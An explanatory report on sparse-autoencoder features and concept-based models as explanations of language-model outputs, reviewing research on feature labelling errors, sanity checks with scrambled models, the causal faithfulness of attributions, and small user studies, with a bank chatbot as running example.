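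Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, suggest that single tokens, the words or word fragments a language model reads, may be too small a unit to help people understand what the model is doing. A small study of a model that detects fake reviews, *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), supports this. All eight participants were confused when they saw only the predictive words, and some made up reasons unrelated to the model. When they also saw descriptions of broader language patterns, they began to reason about those patterns instead of guessing from single words.

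A chatbot can also explain its answers in sentences, but an unrelated model's explanation of the same answer works nearly as well. Researchers have therefore looked inside the model for features that could provide better explanations.

### Finding patterns inside the model

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long row of numbers, called its activations. People can rarely interpret a single number, because it tends to vary with many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites the row as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. These patterns are the model's internal features.

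z = f(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Here x is the row of activations for one token, and z lists how active each feature is. The function f sets most entries of z to zero. Each column of W₂ holds one feature's pattern, and x̂ is the row rebuilt from the active features. Training adjusts the weights (W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂) so that x̂ comes close to x while only a few features are active. Kerrigan and colleagues used a news classifier and chose a layer that produces 768 numbers per token. Their autoencoder has 6,144 features, and only eight can be active at once.

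Suppose the activations are two numbers, (4, 3), and the dictionary has three patterns: "sport" is (1, 0), "money" is (0, 1) and "law" is (0.8, 0.6). The autoencoder can rebuild (4, 3) as 4 × sport + 3 × money, or as 5 × law. Because of the limit on active features, training favours the second, which needs only one. But both are exact, so a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the autoencoder has found the patterns the model uses.

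### From activations to a ranked list

The features come without labels, and there are too many for people to label by hand. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe the usual solution. They run the model on a large collection of text and save short passages that activate a feature, highlighting the words where it is active. Another language model reads the passages and writes a label. A language model then uses the label to predict which other passages activate the feature, or whether the right words are highlighted in them. The label's score depends on how often these predictions are right.

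Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, used these steps to build a complete display for a model that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text:

1. **Record the activations.** They trained a language model as a detector and applied autoencoders to four of its layers. For each feature, they kept its highest activation anywhere in the text.
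2. **Label the features.** Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote a description of each feature from ten texts. It then had to predict from the description how active the feature was in 50 texts. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings.
3. **Drop the unclear features.** In the main version, only features with a label score above 0.7 remained.
4. **Make the decision again.** They trained a logistic regression, an additive model, on the remaining features. Each feature's contribution is its weight times its activation.
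5. **List the top k.** The display shows the features with the largest contributions, along with their labels.

The result was about as accurate as the original detector. Its F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, was 96.8 on familiar kinds of text, compared with 98.0 for the original. On one set of unfamiliar kinds, it scored 75.4, compared with 75.2 for the original.

These are some of the most influential features in their detectors of AI-written peer reviews, the reports that researchers write on each other's papers. Positive contributions count towards "AI", and the figures are averages over many reviews.

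| Label (shortened) | Label score | Average contribution | Active in human / AI reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asking for more detail | 0.866 | +1.002 | 1,400 / 79,922 |
| Academic review feedback or decisions | 0.870 | +0.814 | 229 / 96,612 |
| Double colons after bold headings | 0.860 | +0.672 | 11 / 54,293 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | 0.866 | −0.919 | 78,205 / 10,209 |

A person accused of submitting an AI-written review could understand most of this list and argue with it. The display can still go wrong at step 2, if the label doesn't describe what activates the feature, and at step 5, if the ranking doesn't reflect what caused the output.

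### When the label is wrong

The label in the second row of the table, "academic review feedback", can't be right. Every text in the collection is an academic review, including the tens of thousands written by people, yet the feature was active in only 229 of the human ones. It must respond to something narrower that AI reviews contain and human reviews mostly lack. Someone told that their review looks AI-written because it contains "academic review feedback" learns nothing, even though the label scored 0.870.

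Dugan and colleagues acknowledge that labels tend to be too broad. Their example is a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the label will probably just be "Tom" and will still get a perfect score. In an informal check, they had language models turn some of the labels into exact search patterns and compared the matches with the features' activations. About half of these labels were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

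*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for exploring internal features, reports a different kind of error. One feature was labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics" but also responded strongly to a passage in which "plant" meant a factory, so it seems to respond mainly to the word, whatever its meaning. Another feature responded to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. A label like "heroes" would fit the passages that activate this feature but would mislead readers into expecting it to cover myths too.

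The choice of passages affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on a wide range of passages cover more of what activates the feature, but can become too vague to be useful. One such label, nouns for "people, places, ideas, or concepts", fits most nouns. Labels based on the most strongly activating passages were often concise and specific, but missed much of what else activates the feature because those passages, like hand-picked test cases, are a poor guide to the rest.

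#### Looking for near misses

A label that is too broad can still pass a test on unrelated texts. Recipes would never show that "academic review feedback" is too broad, but ordinary human reviews do. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) therefore look for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive. These sentences disproved labels more effectively and exposed biases in existing labelling methods. The researchers also split each label into separate parts, since one feature can respond to several unrelated things, and revise it in repeated rounds.

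A builder can do the same by hand for the few features that appear most often in a display. For a feature labeled "plants", the near misses would include sentences about gardens that never use the word "plant". Sentences about factories that do use the word would test for the opposite error, in which the feature responds to text its label doesn't cover.

#### Testing the feature without a label

A label can make a feature seem more or less meaningful than it is. Paulo and Belrose (2025) avoid this problem in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* by testing features without labels. A person sees five short passages, four of which activate the feature, and has to pick the one that doesn't. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

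Paulo and Belrose tested themselves on 56 features from a small language model. They were right 65% of the time on average, and 78% when the passages activated the feature most strongly. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, did well or badly on mostly the same features (a correlation of 0.85), so a builder could use a model for a first pass. But Paulo and Belrose know far more about such features than a bank customer does.

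#### Why a high label score is not enough

Even an accurate label doesn't show that the feature reflects anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the learned weights of language models with random numbers, much as in the scrambling tests for heatmaps. They trained autoencoders on the scrambled models and labelled the features as usual. In many settings, these labels scored about as well as those from the trained models.

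Features from scrambled models tended to respond to one word or a few, while those from the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. A label such as "the word 'thorough'" can score highly on a scrambled model because a word keeps a recognisable pattern of activations even when the model has learned nothing about it. The gap between trained and scrambled models was clearer for the smallest models, so the problem is not universal.

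In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept parts of the autoencoder, rather than the model, at or near random values during training. These autoencoders reached an average label score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In another test, they created artificial activations from 3,200 known patterns, some much more common than others. Three of four popular types of autoencoder found only 7% to 9% of the patterns, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth found 43%. All four mostly missed the rare patterns, so a display that uses them may leave out a pattern that an unusual answer depends on.

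A label score is useful for discarding bad labels. To claim that the features themselves are meaningful, the builder should also show that they score higher than features from a scrambled model.

### When the ranking is wrong

A feature can be active and correctly labeled without affecting the answer, or its effect can be quite different from what the label suggests. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. The direct way to test a feature's effect is to change the feature inside the model and see how the output changes.

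In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and sentences from film reviews. They trained a separate simple model, called a probe, to predict from the internal features whether a sentence was positive or negative. SHAP then gave each feature's contribution to the probe's prediction. To measure real effects, they raised each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and recorded how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They compared the results with a run in which the autoencoder rebuilt the activations without edits, so that reconstruction errors didn't count as effects.

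The table shows how well the contributions matched the measured effects. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Source of the ranking | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, additive probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| SHAP, small neural network as probe | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Weights of the additive probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |

Only the correlations of 0.256, 0.279 and 0.410 were statistically significant. At a correlation of 0.256, the SHAP ranking accounts for about 7% of the variation in the ranking by size of effect. Agreement on the direction of the effects was worse, so a display based on these contributions could show a feature as making the answer more positive when it made it more negative.

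These contributions were averages over many sentences, but a display explains one output. For single sentences, counting only active features, the additive probe's SHAP contributions had average correlations of 0.202 with the size of the effect and 0.144 with its direction. Both correlations are weak, though the one with direction is better than for the averaged contributions. In a further test with known answers, the methods were fairly good at finding features that changed when the researchers added a positive or negative phrase, but hardly better than chance when the researchers removed such a word.

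SHAP may have described the probe correctly. The probe and GPT-2 are different models, and a feature that helps the probe predict the tone of a review need not influence what GPT-2 writes next. The measure of real effects was also rough, since the preference for "wonderful" moved in the expected direction for only 70% to 77% of the edited sentences. The result is therefore better evidence against explaining a stand-in for the chatbot than against SHAP itself. It is also a reason not to rely on agreement between methods. With the neural-network probe, SHAP and two gradient methods had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other, but all three matched the measured effects poorly.

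Dugan and colleagues got better results with a detector that makes its decisions directly from the listed features, without a stand-in. They gave a language model the label of one feature and asked it to rewrite a text to remove only that feature. The change in the detector's score correlated with the feature's contribution at 0.69 to 0.81 on peer reviews and 0.36 to 0.62 on a much more varied collection of texts. This tests the label and the ranking together, because a rewrite based on a wrong label would leave the real feature in place. The rewrites also changed other features, so even a perfect list would not have produced a correlation of 1.

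They also tested whole lists of features by having a language model rewrite AI-written texts. When they only asked the model to make a text sound more human, the detector's verdict changed in at most 8.7% of cases. When they gave the model the list of active features, and a new list after each of three rewrites, the verdict changed in 60% to 100% of cases. This suggests that the lists covered most of what the detector relied on. It also means that anyone who receives such a list can use it to evade the detector.

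A builder who tests many features will find some apparent effects by chance. Among 116 features with no effect, a test with a 5% error rate would flag about six. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* proposes switching features off in paired comparisons while limiting the share of false discoveries. The method also lets the builder stop testing at any point without raising the error rate.

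### Building the concepts into the model

Instead of searching a finished model for patterns, a developer can train the model to work through named concepts from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this with Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. Just before the model chooses each word, its activations pass through a layer of concepts, and the score for every possible word is a sum:

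score of a word = sum of the concepts' contributions + remainder

Suppose, with invented figures, that the word "refund" has a score of 7.0. The feature "bank fees" contributes 3.1, "customer complaints" 1.9, "polite tone" 0.4 and the remainder 1.6. Removing "bank fees" from this sum lowers the score by exactly 3.1. The ranking of features for one word is therefore correct by design, as in an additive credit model, and needs no surrogate model.

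The concepts also have names before training begins. Madsen and colleagues had a language model tag 44 million passages, merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained another model to apply them to the training text. A common objection to deleting words to see which ones mattered is that it gives the model unusual input. This objection doesn't apply to Steerling-8B, because it learns by filling in masked words.

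A common worry is that such a model will be less capable. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In tests on models of different sizes, adding concepts reduced performance only slightly, the reduction did not grow with scale, and the measures of interpretability improved. These results come from the developer and concern a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), far smaller than the leading chatbots, so they don't yet show that a bank could use this method without losing quality.

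The design leaves three problems for a display:

- **A concept can carry more than its name says.** Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also holds hidden information about gender. Its contribution is correct, but the label is incomplete. Training discourages this without ruling it out.
- **The remainder has no name.** If it is large, the listed concepts explain little of the answer. The display should show its size, just as a refusal letter can report how many points its reasons leave out.
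- **The earlier steps stay hidden.** The sum shows that "bank fees" raised the score of "refund", but not how the model got from the customer's question to "bank fees". Madsen and colleagues say plainly that they don't claim to make the whole model understandable.

An answer also contains many words, each with its own sum, and the builder still has to combine these sums into one short list. Removing a concept early in the answer can change every word that follows.

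### Who has tested these displays

The people who have tried tools for exploring internal features already knew about such features. Li and colleagues tested one tool, ConceptViz, with 12 computer science students who had all taken part in research on language models and knew something about sparse autoencoders. After the students used the tool for 40 minutes, their average ratings on ten questions ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5. The study had no comparison group, and it reported ratings and comments but did not report how often participants understood a feature correctly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the study may miss difficulties novices would have.

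Kerrigan and colleagues tested their tool, SAEfarer, with five PhD students who work on explaining models, and even they had trouble with some features. They asked to see whole texts instead of short snippets, because the snippets did not always show what a feature meant. Copying a snippet into the tool's test box could also give different activations, since words outside the snippet had affected the original result. If specialists need the surrounding text to understand a feature, a customer is unlikely to understand it from a label of a few words.

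No published study seems to have tested whether laypeople understand a ranked list of a chatbot's internal features, or make better decisions with one, though the field is young and a little-known study may exist. The nearest evidence comes from *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), which tested models that make predictions through named concepts. Seeing the concepts made laypeople agree with the model more often and improved their accuracy. When they could correct the concepts, they agreed with the model even more often, but their accuracy rose only if they were using the less accurate model. The researchers see a risk of over-trust. The models made single predictions for a set task, which are much easier to check than a chatbot's answers.

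A bank could test such a display with the four-group design used for loan staff. The placebo would be fluent labels of features that had no effect on the answer. Until there is evidence from such tests, internal features are better suited to specialists looking for faults than to customers. For the late-fee question, the bank could instead find the policy sentence whose removal changes the chatbot's answer and quote it to the customer.
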